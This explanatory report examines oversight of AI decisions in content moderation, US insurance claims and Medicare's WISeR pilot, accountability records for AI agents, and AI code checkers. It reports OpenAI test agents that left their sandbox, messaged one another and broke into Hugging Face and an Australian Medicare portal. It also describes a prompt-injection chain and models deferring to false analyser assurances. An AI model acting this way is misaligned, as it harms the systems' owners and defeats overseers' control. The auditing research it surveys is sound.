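A dispute body's decision doesn't bind the platform, so even a correct one may change nothing. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* lists the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions among the system's main problem areas.

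### Experiments with AI help

Published moderation data can't show how the AI's label affected the person who made the decision. Researchers can measure this effect in experiments because they control the AI's advice and know the right answer.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier step, in which ordinary users report illegal posts. Each of the 450 participants in Germany looked through a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose which provision of German law an illegal post had broken. The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to each of three groups. One group saw a single AI recommendation with a short explanation, another saw AI-written arguments for and against several provisions, and the third had no AI help.

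In both AI groups, the advice was sound for one illegal post and misleading for the other. The table shows how often participants chose the right provision.

| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound advice | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Misleading advice | 46.0% | 74.0% |

A single recommendation did far more damage when it was wrong. When it was right, participants who saw one recommendation were faster, taking a median of 204 seconds against 236, and slightly more accurate, though the difference in accuracy could have been due to chance. On these figures, the single recommendation produces more correct reports only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Hartmann and colleagues' results suggest that this standard could be hard to meet for subtle hate speech.

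Participants made the most mistakes when the AI suggested a provision close in meaning to the right one, and the fewest when the suggestion was irrelevant. Doctors in the paediatric discharge trial had similar trouble with wrong expansions of abbreviations, which were also plausible. Seeing arguments on both sides helped most with these near misses.

Trained coders found no reliable difference between the three groups in how well participants explained their reports. The arguments also didn't lead to milder penalties, even though participants who saw them chose the right law more often. When the AI favoured a provision that was too broad, most participants in both AI groups chose a severe penalty such as removal (82% with one recommendation and 92% with arguments, a difference that wasn't statistically significant).

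The experiment also can't show whether AI help leads people to report harmless posts, because the researchers excluded participants who did so, or who had technical problems, from the analysis. On a real platform, such false reports would add to the moderators' queue and might lead to wrongful removals.

Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, tested people who judged disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. They took 100 real disputes and made altered versions in which one side added something that shouldn't affect the judgement, such as an empty web link or an irrelevant remark that lengthened its statement. Fifty participants then rated the disputes on a five-point scale, from strong support for the business to strong support for the customer, with or without a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI.

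Without suggestions, participants showed five biases in favour of the more powerful side. The suggestions reduced most of these biases but strengthened or introduced a few others. Suggestions that gave reasons against one side, instead of for the other, could also move participants towards the weaker side.

The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions in this experiment themselves, using the majority verdicts and best arguments of Dianping's volunteer moderators. The results therefore show how people respond to generally good advice, but not how often they would follow a wrong label. The participants were also ordinary users of such apps, and the researchers advised them to take a break after ten cases a day. A professional moderator with a long queue has much less time to disagree with the AI.

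## What happens when staff sign off on AI decisions about insurance claims?

Clinicians who review claims for an insurer also have long queues, and their employer saves money when they refuse a claim. The insurer can therefore profit from a wrong refusal, whereas a hospital doctor gains nothing from missing an error in a discharge summary.

The process usually starts when a doctor's office bills the insurer or asks it to approve a treatment in advance (prior authorisation). Software compares the request with the coverage rules or gives it a score. It may approve clear cases automatically and send the rest to a nurse or doctor who works for the insurer or its contractor. If that person signs a refusal, the patient gets a letter that may not mention AI. The letter doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on the file, or whether they opened it at all.

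### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported on PxDx, software that the US insurer Cigna used to check whether the diagnosis on a bill was one it accepted for the test or procedure billed. If it wasn't, a Cigna doctor signed the refusal, often in a large batch. According to internal records, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

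That adds up to about 100 hours of work. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of more than 70 doctors working full time for two months. Some claims could have been reviewed carefully, but not many. Even if doctors spent no time on the rest, they could have given a full minute to at most 2% of all claims.

Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures. The company said its reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care, though a refused claim could still leave a patient with the bill.

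The review times are strong evidence that doctors didn't read most of the files, but they don't show that the refusals were wrong. If Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses was sound, many of the refusals may have been correct under the company's rules. Long review times would be much weaker evidence of careful review, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether Cigna had wrongly refused to pay.

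### nH Predict and the 90% error rate

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Patients have sued two insurers, UnitedHealthcare and Humana, for allegedly using it to refuse care they needed. GZERO Media's *Get AI out of my health care* reports the patients' claim that the tool has a 90% error rate.

The 90% figure comes from appeals. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' explanation that "nine of 10 appealed denials were ultimately reversed." The complaint against UnitedHealth also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 denials that nobody rechecked. The 90% also describes the insurer's decisions, not the estimates behind them, and a reviewer could have made a bad decision from a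 reasonable estimate.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and doesn't make coverage decisions. But in November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's estimates. If that is right, a low override rate would be weak evidence that the tool is accurate, because staff had orders to follow it.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims against UnitedHealth but let the breach-of-contract claims proceed. The Petrie-Flom Center reports that in March 2026 the court ordered the defendants to disclose the AI's error rates. Those rates could be misleading if they are based on comparing the AI's estimate of a patient's stay with the actual stay. Patients who can't afford to pay for their own care will often leave when the insurer stops paying, so a stay that was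 cut short can make the estimate look accurate.

### A Medicare pilot in six states

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Original Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026, the agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, covers more than a dozen services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A different private contractor reviews requests in each state.

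According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, contractors normally have three days to answer a prior authorisation request, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. Software can approve requests, but a human clinician must review every refusal. The patient's doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The doctor can also treat the patient without prior authorisation, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

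In BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, the head of Humata Health, the contractor in Oklahoma, says its AI "can only be used to say yes." If the AI can't find all the required information, a nurse or doctor reviews the request. The AI therefore can't refuse care by itself, but it may still influence the reviewer, who knows it didn't approve the request. And if the AI wrongly approves a treatment, no reviewer sees the request.

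The same article describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful spinal condition. His state's contractor, Virtix Health, refused a steroid injection three times, and he learned that AI was involved only on the third refusal. He concluded that no person had made the decision. Under CMS's rules, a clinician should have reviewed each refusal, but a patient has no practical way to check whether a review happened or how careful it was.

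### Who profits from a refusal

Contractors earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, puts that share at up to 20%.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards. Contractors earn nothing from a refusal if the doctor gets it reversed by resubmitting the request or appealing. They receive at most one payment per patient for each service and bear the cost of handling resubmissions. CMS also audits their decisions, reduces payments for inaccurate or late ones, and can expel a contractor that performs poorly. The agency argues that the pilot protects patients from unnecessary procedures that could cause pain, bleeding or infection.

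These are real incentives to make accurate decisions, but most of them depend on somebody challenging the refusal. Audits happen without a challenge, though their financial penalty seems small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained CMS's reporting guide through a lawsuit and found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. In the example above, a contractor with a poor score would still earn $180 or more.

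A wrong refusal is therefore profitable if the patient gives up, but not if the doctor fights it. Patients also can't use the normal appeal process until Medicare has denied a claim, so someone who goes without treatment because of a refusal never has a claim to appeal.

### What the pilot's figures show

CMS has published little about how the pilot is going. In June 2026, 31 House Democrats complained that the agency had "not yet released comprehensive data", according to Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. They asked for denial and appeal rates, the number of overturned decisions and the findings of the first audit.

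Much of what outsiders know comes from records EFF obtained. According to EFF, two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more requests than it approved. Terzo cites the same release of about 1,000 pages but reports 5,944 refusals by two contractors. The two counts may cover different contractors or stages of review, but official totals are necessary because of such conflicts.

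Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a *Washington Post* report that about 62% of requests in Texas received initial approval, rising to 84% after a physician's review. The reviewing physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had failed at first, or about 58%. This would be a good sign if they did so before the contractor sent a refusal, because it would mean they often overrode the first result. But if they did so only after doctors had challenged a refusal, the contractor had first refused many requests that it later accepted.

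Approval rates can also have nothing to do with the AI. About a month before the launch, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. An analyst who didn't know this might think an algorithm had evaluated those requests and approved them all.

A rising refusal rate can be just as misleading. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* explains that providers with an average approval rate of at least 80% received a one-year exemption from review. Suppose half of all requests come from providers with a 90% approval rate and half from providers with a 50% rate. The contractor refuses 30% of requests at first. Once the first group is exempt, it refuses 50% of the requests it still reviews, even though neither the AI nor the reviewers have changed.

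So far, CMS's known enforcement has mostly concerned delays and paperwork. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Arizona's had sent no decision letters at all. CMS also questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and its pattern of denials. The New Jersey and Arizona contractors blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems. CMS later required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour deadline, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

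An overseer can detect a missed deadline by comparing two timestamps, but detecting a wrong refusal requires someone who can read the medical file and apply the coverage rules. A regulator may therefore get a contractor to decide claims faster without learning whether its decisions are right.

*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the best evidence on the pilot's overall effect, a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. In the first six months, use of steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of untargeted services did not change significantly. The data also covered patients outside Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients was probably larger.

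These figures include treatments that doctors stopped requesting, which a refusal rate leaves out. But they can't show how many of the treatments patients didn't receive would have helped. Levin-Scherz considers the targeted services low-value care but accepts that some patients might benefit from them.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Many Americans get their Medicare coverage from private insurers through Medicare Advantage plans. These plans often require prior authorisation, and more information is available about their appeals. The plans refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to figures that Terzo links to. Patients and doctors appealed about one in ten refusals and won about four in five of those appeals.

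That means roughly 330,000 reversals, or 8% of all refusals. Without further assumptions, the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 8% to 98%, for the same reason that we can't calculate the error rate of content moderation from successful appeals. The pattern is similar among insurers generally. The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny* cites an analysis of limited data in which patients appealed only 7% of denied claims and won two-thirds of those appeals.

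The Medicare Advantage figures are good evidence that plans refuse many requests they should approve, but they provide almost no evidence about AI because they don't separate refusals that involved AI from those that didn't. A reversal may also mean that the doctor supplied a missing document, so both the AI and the reviewer could have been right on the information they had. High reversal rates also aren't new. Becker's Payer Issues mentions a 2018 government report in which Medicare Advantage plans reversed 75% of appealed denials.

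### The records an auditor needs

To tell whether the AI or the reviewer caused a wrong denial, an auditor needs to see what the AI recommended before anyone signed off. CMS says its audits check whether contractors' determinations follow Medicare's coverage criteria. Such an audit can find wrong denials, but it can't trace them to the AI unless the contractor saved the AI's recommendations.

The auditor also needs the time each reviewer spent on each case, because an overall average can hide the difference between a reviewer who reads every file and one who signs in bulk. Cigna's average was so low that this hardly mattered, but an average of four minutes could come from one reviewer who spends eight minutes per case and another who spends almost none.

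Comparing reviewers' override rates can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose an insurer randomly assigns 1,000 AI-recommended refusals to each of two reviewers, and one overrides 20 while the other overrides 300. Because the assignment is random, each group should contain about the same number of bad recommendations. If that number is 20, the second reviewer has wrongly overridden at least 280. If it is 300, the first has missed at least 280. For any number in between, the two reviewers' errors add up to at least 280, so at least 14% of the 2,000 decisions are wrong. An auditor would have to recheck some cases to find out which reviewer is responsible, and the method fails if one reviewer gets the harder cases.

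Finally, the auditor needs to know what happened to people who didn't appeal. Some will have recovered without the treatment, some will have got worse, and some will have paid for it themselves. Magnuson offered to pay for his injection, which could have cost $600. If a patient pays and doesn't appeal, the contractor's records will show a refusal that was never overturned, just as they would if the treatment had been unnecessary.

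## Who can see what when an AI acts through tools and other software?

When an AI agent acts through tools, several companies usually each hold part of the record, and often nobody holds all of it. By contrast, an insurer can keep the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the refusal letter in one file, though outsiders rarely get to read it.

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to track a rival shop's prices. One check might go like this:

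1. An employee asks the agent for the rival's latest prices.
2. The agent's software sends the request to a language model, along with instructions and a list of tools the model can use.
3. The model replies with a request to open a page on the rival's website.
4. The software passes this to a browser tool, which runs on another company's servers.
5. The page loads slowly, and a badly written retry rule makes the software request it 5,000 times.
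6. The website goes down, and the rival shop's owner loses an afternoon's sales.

The model asked for one page. The agent's software, a mediation layer with no person in it, turned that into 5,000 requests.

### What each party can see

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence about an agent is divided. The provider that hosts the model logs the time, session and customer account for each call to it, but doesn't see what the agent does in the outside world. The operator, who builds and runs the agent, controls its instructions, tools and software. The affected party sees the harmful action but not the account behind it. The table applies this to the price check and adds the other parties involved.

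| Party | Can see | Usually can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee who asked | The request and the agent's final answer | The 5,000 page requests |
| Retailer (operator) | Instructions, tools, software and its own logs | What happened to the rival's website |
| Model provider | Text sent to the model, its replies, the time and the account | What the software did with each reply |
| Browser tool company | The pages requested, when, and by which customer | Why the agent wanted them |
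| Rival's web host | The traffic and the address it came from | The model, the session and the account |
| Rival shop's owner | A website that has stopped working | Who or what caused it |

The provider can work out some of what happened, because the model's reply contains the request to open the page and the software normally sends the result back in the next call. But the provider sees only the software's version of that result. In this case, the provider's log might contain one page request and one error message, which would look harmless.

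An investigator can reconstruct what happened by asking each company in turn, with a court order if necessary. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual incidents but argue that it will be too slow once agents cause many of them. Whether they are right depends on how common such incidents become, which nobody knows. But even a single serious incident can be hard to reconstruct.

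### Two investigations of one intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the tests.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible and which company credentials the agents had touched, but it didn't know which model they used, or even whether a provider hosted that model or the attacker ran it privately.

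OpenAI had the other half of the record. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11–13 | Agents break into parts of its production systems | Its tests continue |
| 16 | Discloses the attack | |
| 17 | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | | Gets an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems, with no known link to Hugging Face |
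| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and reports that an OpenAI hostname and the same storage account appeared in its own investigation | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents used for storage, and contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, yet on 17 July OpenAI was asking Hugging Face whether it should worry about OpenAI's own data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had by then reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

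The two companies made the connection because the same credentials, hostname and storage account appeared in both investigations. This took some luck, because the alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which according to OpenAI played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look.

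OpenAI was both the provider and the operator here, so it had access to far more of the record than a provider normally would. But knowledge was split within the company. In late May, one team had noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, when responders dealt with an earlier break-in by agents, the leaders of incident response still didn't realise how significant those messages were.

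The outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, but they saw only part of the company's half. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

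### A breach that the victim may not have noticed

Hugging Face at least knew that somebody had attacked it. In another incident, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, after failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent hacked into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

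OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister complained OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach.

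Services Australia received the email 83 days after the breach. At most 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the incident, and OpenAI then took at least 29 more to tell the agency. Better tracing of agents could have shortened only the first period, because by the second OpenAI already knew what had happened. Even a shorter first period is doubtful, because nothing in the published timeline suggests that the agency had noticed the intrusion, and it wouldn't have asked for a trace unless it had.

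### Finding the account behind an agent

For victims who do notice, Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two halves of the record. An authorised party, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive string of characters where the agent will read it. For example, it could put a made-up reference code in a message to a customer service agent. The agent's software sends the message to the model, so the code ends up in the provider's log next to the operator's account.

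The authorised party then sends the code to each participating provider, along with the time the agent read it. The provider searches only the sessions active around that time and gets a list of matching accounts. It can warn or suspend the operator directly, or pass the result to investigators. Nobody outside the provider sees unrelated conversations.

A short time window greatly reduces the work of searching. If a provider handles 144 million model calls a day, spread evenly, a ten-minute window contains one million of them. A short window also reduces false matches. A random code is very unlikely to appear by chance, but if it is on a public web page, other people's agents may read it too.

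The method works only under certain conditions:

- **Hosted model:** A provider has to run the model and keep logs linked to accounts. An agent whose model runs on the operator's own computers leaves no such log.
- **Access to the agent:** The authorised party has to get text in front of the agent and know roughly when the agent read it. This is easy if the agent answers messages. If the agent chooses where to go, the authorised party has to guess its next stop and put a code there in advance.
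- **An honest provider:** The provider has to search its logs faithfully, answer only legitimate requests, and keep them confidential from the operator.
- **An intact code:** The exact characters have to reach the model.

The simple version also assumes that the operator isn't trying to hide, as with the retailer in the price-checking example. In tests with such operators, the search found every code that the researchers had put into simulated conversations or planted in server responses during a hacking exercise. These tests used research datasets, and no provider tried the method on its real logs in the study.

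Getting the code to the model was less reliable, because many agents simplify a web page before the model reads it. Rule-based simplification kept nearly all the codes for which Chocron and colleagues show results. When another language model simplified the page, each of those codes got through more than 60% of the time. The chart shows only the top eight of 30 results, so typical results may be worse. Codes in file names or visible text survived better than codes in hidden parts of a page. Adding more hidden codes may not help much, since software that removes one will probably remove the others too.

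Hugging Face might have been able to use this method even after the attack, because the string doesn't have to be planted. Any text the agent read works if it is long enough and unique within the time window. Hugging Face could have picked distinctive text from a private file the agents had opened and sent it to the main providers. OpenAI would then have needed to search its internal test runs as well as its customers' accounts, since no customer was involved.

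### Measuring how much of the chain an auditor can recover

Finding the account identifies the operator, but an auditor may also need to know who asked for the action and which component went wrong. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a typical chain of responsibility as running from the user to the agent, then to a skill (a packaged ability that the agent can load), a tool and an outside service. They propose two measures of how well an auditor can recover such chains:

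- **Attribution completeness** is the share of actions for which the auditor can recover the whole chain.
- **Attribution chain depth** is the average length of the chain that the auditor can recover.

Suppose two companies each have an agent that has taken 100 actions, and each action involves a chain of five links: user, agent, skill, tool and outside service. Company A's records contain the full chain for 50 actions and only the outside service for the other 50. Company B's records are missing the user for all 100 actions but contain the other four links.

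| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions with a full chain | 50 | 0 |
| Attribution completeness | 50% | 0% |
| Links recovered in total | 50 × 5 + 50 × 1 = 300 | 100 × 4 = 400 |
| Attribution chain depth | 3 | 4 |

Company B does better on depth and much worse on completeness. Its records would be more useful for finding a faulty tool, but they can't show who asked for any of the 100 actions. Neither measure shows which link is missing, so an auditor should report the missing link separately.

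Both measures can also look too good if the records leave out some actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, its log contains 800, and 600 of those have a full chain, completeness is 75% when calculated from logged actions but 60% when calculated from all actions. Nian and colleagues therefore also measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the record.

A missing field in a log can make a whole kind of rule impossible to check. If a company requires a manager's approval for every large payment, but its log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether any payment broke the rule. Logging more payments in the same format wouldn't help.

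Recording more doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe software that checks and records each tool call before it runs. The software added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, but it recorded only the session and the component that made the call, not the full chain of requests that led to it. Recording the full chain is harder when it spans several companies, because they have to attach a shared identifier to each task and pass it on.

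Once the record of which agent did what is lost, it is difficult to reconstruct. In one method, each agent leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text it writes, which an auditor can use to identify the agent. When researchers removed all the agents' names from the records, this method identified the right agent only 22–24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the other methods they tested.

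### Recording what passes between steps

Ordinary agent logs list model calls and tool calls, but many faults arise when the software moves information from one place to another. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give an example with five steps:

1. An agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction.
2. The page is so long that the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room, and drops one of the user's rules.
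3. The software saves some of the page's content, including the instruction, to the agent's long-term memory.
4. In a later session, the agent retrieves the instruction and does something the user had prohibited.
5. The software restores the user's files, but the server that runs the model keeps some data from the abandoned work.

An auditor reading a log of tool calls could see the prohibited action in step 4, but not where the instruction came from or what had happened to the user's rule.

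Shah and Kathrotia's solution is to have the software create a record whenever it moves information, for example when it shortens a conversation, saves something to memory or undoes an action. Each record identifies what went in, what came out, where it came from and who authorised it. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous record, so an auditor can detect later changes. The software makes these records without relying on the model's own account, because an agent's transcript may not match what was done.

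The researchers tested this on 240 simulated agent runs, after planting a fault in half of them. With the new records, an automated search found the exact step that caused the fault in 118 of the 120 faulty runs (98.3%). With only a log of tool calls, it found 20, and with a standard format for tracing agents, it found 13. When they removed the information linking each piece of content to its source from the new records, the success rate fell to 48.3%.

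The size of the improvement partly reflects how the researchers designed the test. They chose six types of fault, and their records include the information needed to find each one. Real faults will be more varied, and some will happen where nobody thought to create a record. Still, analysis cannot recover information that the software never saved.

Each record takes up only about 500 bytes, but the operator's software creates the records and the operator keeps them. Shah and Kathrotia assume that the operator won't rewrite them. That assumption is reasonable for the retailer that wants to know why its agent overloaded a website. A regulator investigating the retailer may need a copy that the retailer can't alter, and the shop's owner won't see the records unless someone shares them.

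### Errors that ordinary software adds

Software can also introduce errors in much simpler products, even if the model never acts through tools. Suppose a clinic's app sends a patient's question to a model and displays the answer:

| What the app does | Model's answer | What the patient sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortens the answer to one sentence | "Take one tablet a day. Stop if you develop a rash." | "Take one tablet a day." |
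| Removes punctuation while reformatting | "Take 2.5 mg." | "Take 25 mg" |
| Displays a saved answer to an earlier question | "Your appointment has moved to Thursday." | "Your appointment is on Tuesday." |

The model's output is correct in each of these cases, so no test of the model alone would reveal the errors. In the formula for delivered errors, they are part of *d*, the rate at which a layer spoils correct output. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, and the app spoils 5% of the correct answers and fixes none of the wrong ones, patients see an error 6.9% of the time.

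Measurements suggest that the software around a model can greatly affect how well an agent performs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, ran the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in nine agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents. Across 23 benchmarks, the average correctness score was about 0.42 with the worst framework and 0.77 with the best. They describe these differences as limited because the frameworks varied even more in planning, tool use and efficiency. But a hospital that tested a model in the best framework and then used it in the worst could get far less accurate results than it expected. Only some of the gap is likely to come from software spoiling good answers, because frameworks also give the model different instructions.

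Shah and Kathrotia cite a set of tests in which software that shortened long conversations kept an average of only 17% of the restrictions users had set. If a model then broke one of the missing restrictions, it would appear to have violated the user's instructions, even though the software had removed that restriction.

Saved data can have an even less visible effect. To save time, a server may keep the results of processing earlier text. Another study cited by Shah and Kathrotia looked at what happens when software undoes part of a conversation but the server keeps those results. In 25 of 63 cases, the leftover data changed the model's decision. An auditor who read the request would find nothing to explain that decision, because the deleted text was no longer there. Clearing the saved data fixed the problem in every case.

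Errors like these can also mislead the people who investigate complaints. If a patient reports that the app left out the warning about a rash, the provider may search its logs, find the warning in the model's answer, and conclude that the patient overlooked it. The clinic can avoid this by saving both the model's answer and the text that appeared on the screen. A program could then compare the two and flag the missing warning the first time the app dropped it, without anyone judging whether the medical advice was right.

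## Do AI checkers catch what human reviewers miss?

A program only has to compare two texts to spot the missing rash warning. Companies also use AI models for checks that require judgement, such as deciding whether code contains a security flaw or whether an agent may delete a folder.

Unlike human reviewers, these checkers don't tire, and they can read every case where a person might only have time for a sample. A developer can also test a checker on thousands of known errors and repeat the test after every update. Most of the evidence on how well checkers work comes from software, where researchers can easily plant an error and see whether human reviewers or checkers find it.

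### A checker that trusts another tool

A static analyser is a program that examines code without running it and reports possible faults. Some security teams pass its findings to a language model, which decides whether the code is really vulnerable. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what the model does when the analyser is wrong.

The study used pairs of functions, which are short sections of a program. One version in each pair had a known security flaw, often a missing check, and the other was the same function after programmers had fixed it. The model had to label each version vulnerable or safe. The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations from four companies, and 16,572 audits.

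The researchers kept the code the same and changed the analyser's notes. Some notes were true, while others gave a false assurance that the flawed version contained the check it lacked, or a false alarm that the fixed version still lacked it. The model could refute either by reading the function. For example, one false assurance cited a check on line 12, but that line contained no check.

The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes, but 64% with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms instead improved its accuracy on the fixed functions. It correctly cleared 67% of them with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because it looked for the check in response to the alarm and found it. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

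Liu and Gao measure this asymmetry as how much false assurances shift a model towards "safe", minus how much false alarms shift it towards "vulnerable", both relative to true notes. Zero would mean that the model follows both equally. They recorded their prediction before running seven new models. The asymmetry averaged 16 percentage points (confidence interval 10 to 24) and was positive for six of the seven. For four of them, false assurances significantly reduced the share of flaws found, by 13 to 19 points.

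This is the worse direction for oversight because if the analyser overlooks a flaw and reports that the code is fine, the model becomes less likely to find it. The second check is therefore weakest on the flaws the first one missed. True notes helped little by comparison. Giving deepseek-chat all of them raised its accuracy by only two points, which could be chance.

### Making the model look

Liu and Gao tried eight remedies. The table shows how each changed the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found when it received false assurances.

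| Remedy | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11, possibly chance |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | +18 at first, about +8 on new code (possibly chance) |
| Print the cited line of code next to the note | No effect |
| Remove all assurances | No effect |
| Audit first without notes, then reconsider with them | +5 |
| Check each claim separately and withhold the refuted ones | +6 |
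| Check each claim separately and list the refuted ones as contradicted by the code | +13 in development, +12 in the final test |
| Audit first, then reconsider with separately checked notes | +6 |

Rewording worked less well on new code than the researchers' earlier tests had suggested. They then changed their method, choosing the best remedy on one set of functions and testing it once on another. That remedy, which checked claims separately and showed the refuted ones, raised the share of flaws found from 54% to 66% and did no harm when the notes were true. With a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was six percentage points and could have been due to chance.

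Printing the cited line showed the model the contradiction directly but didn't help. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat only to verify the claims, however, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could usually find the error but often didn't look for it. Difficulty may explain part of the gap, since one line can prove that a check exists, while proving that it is absent requires reading the whole function.

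This partly resembles automation bias, because the model moves on when the analyser reports that a check is in place. But the physicians in Pakistan accepted wrong diagnoses they could have rejected, whereas the models mostly rejected false alarms. Fatigue and a long queue also can't explain the model's behaviour. Liu and Gao suggest that an assurance gives the model a reason to stop searching, but training that rewards agreement could have a similar effect.

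A separate check is also easier to enforce with software than with people. A developer can make it run before every audit, though this doubles the number of calls to the model. The hospital nurses were required to double-check, but their checks were rarely independent.

The researchers wrote the false notes themselves, and real analysers make different mistakes. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, and a stronger model might check more carefully.

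### When nobody in the team owns the result

When several agents divide a job, they can each check their own part without any of them checking the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its two goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 of them had sepsis, the agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which to give up.

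Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's share was about 59 percentage points lower, a difference of 16 to 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two.

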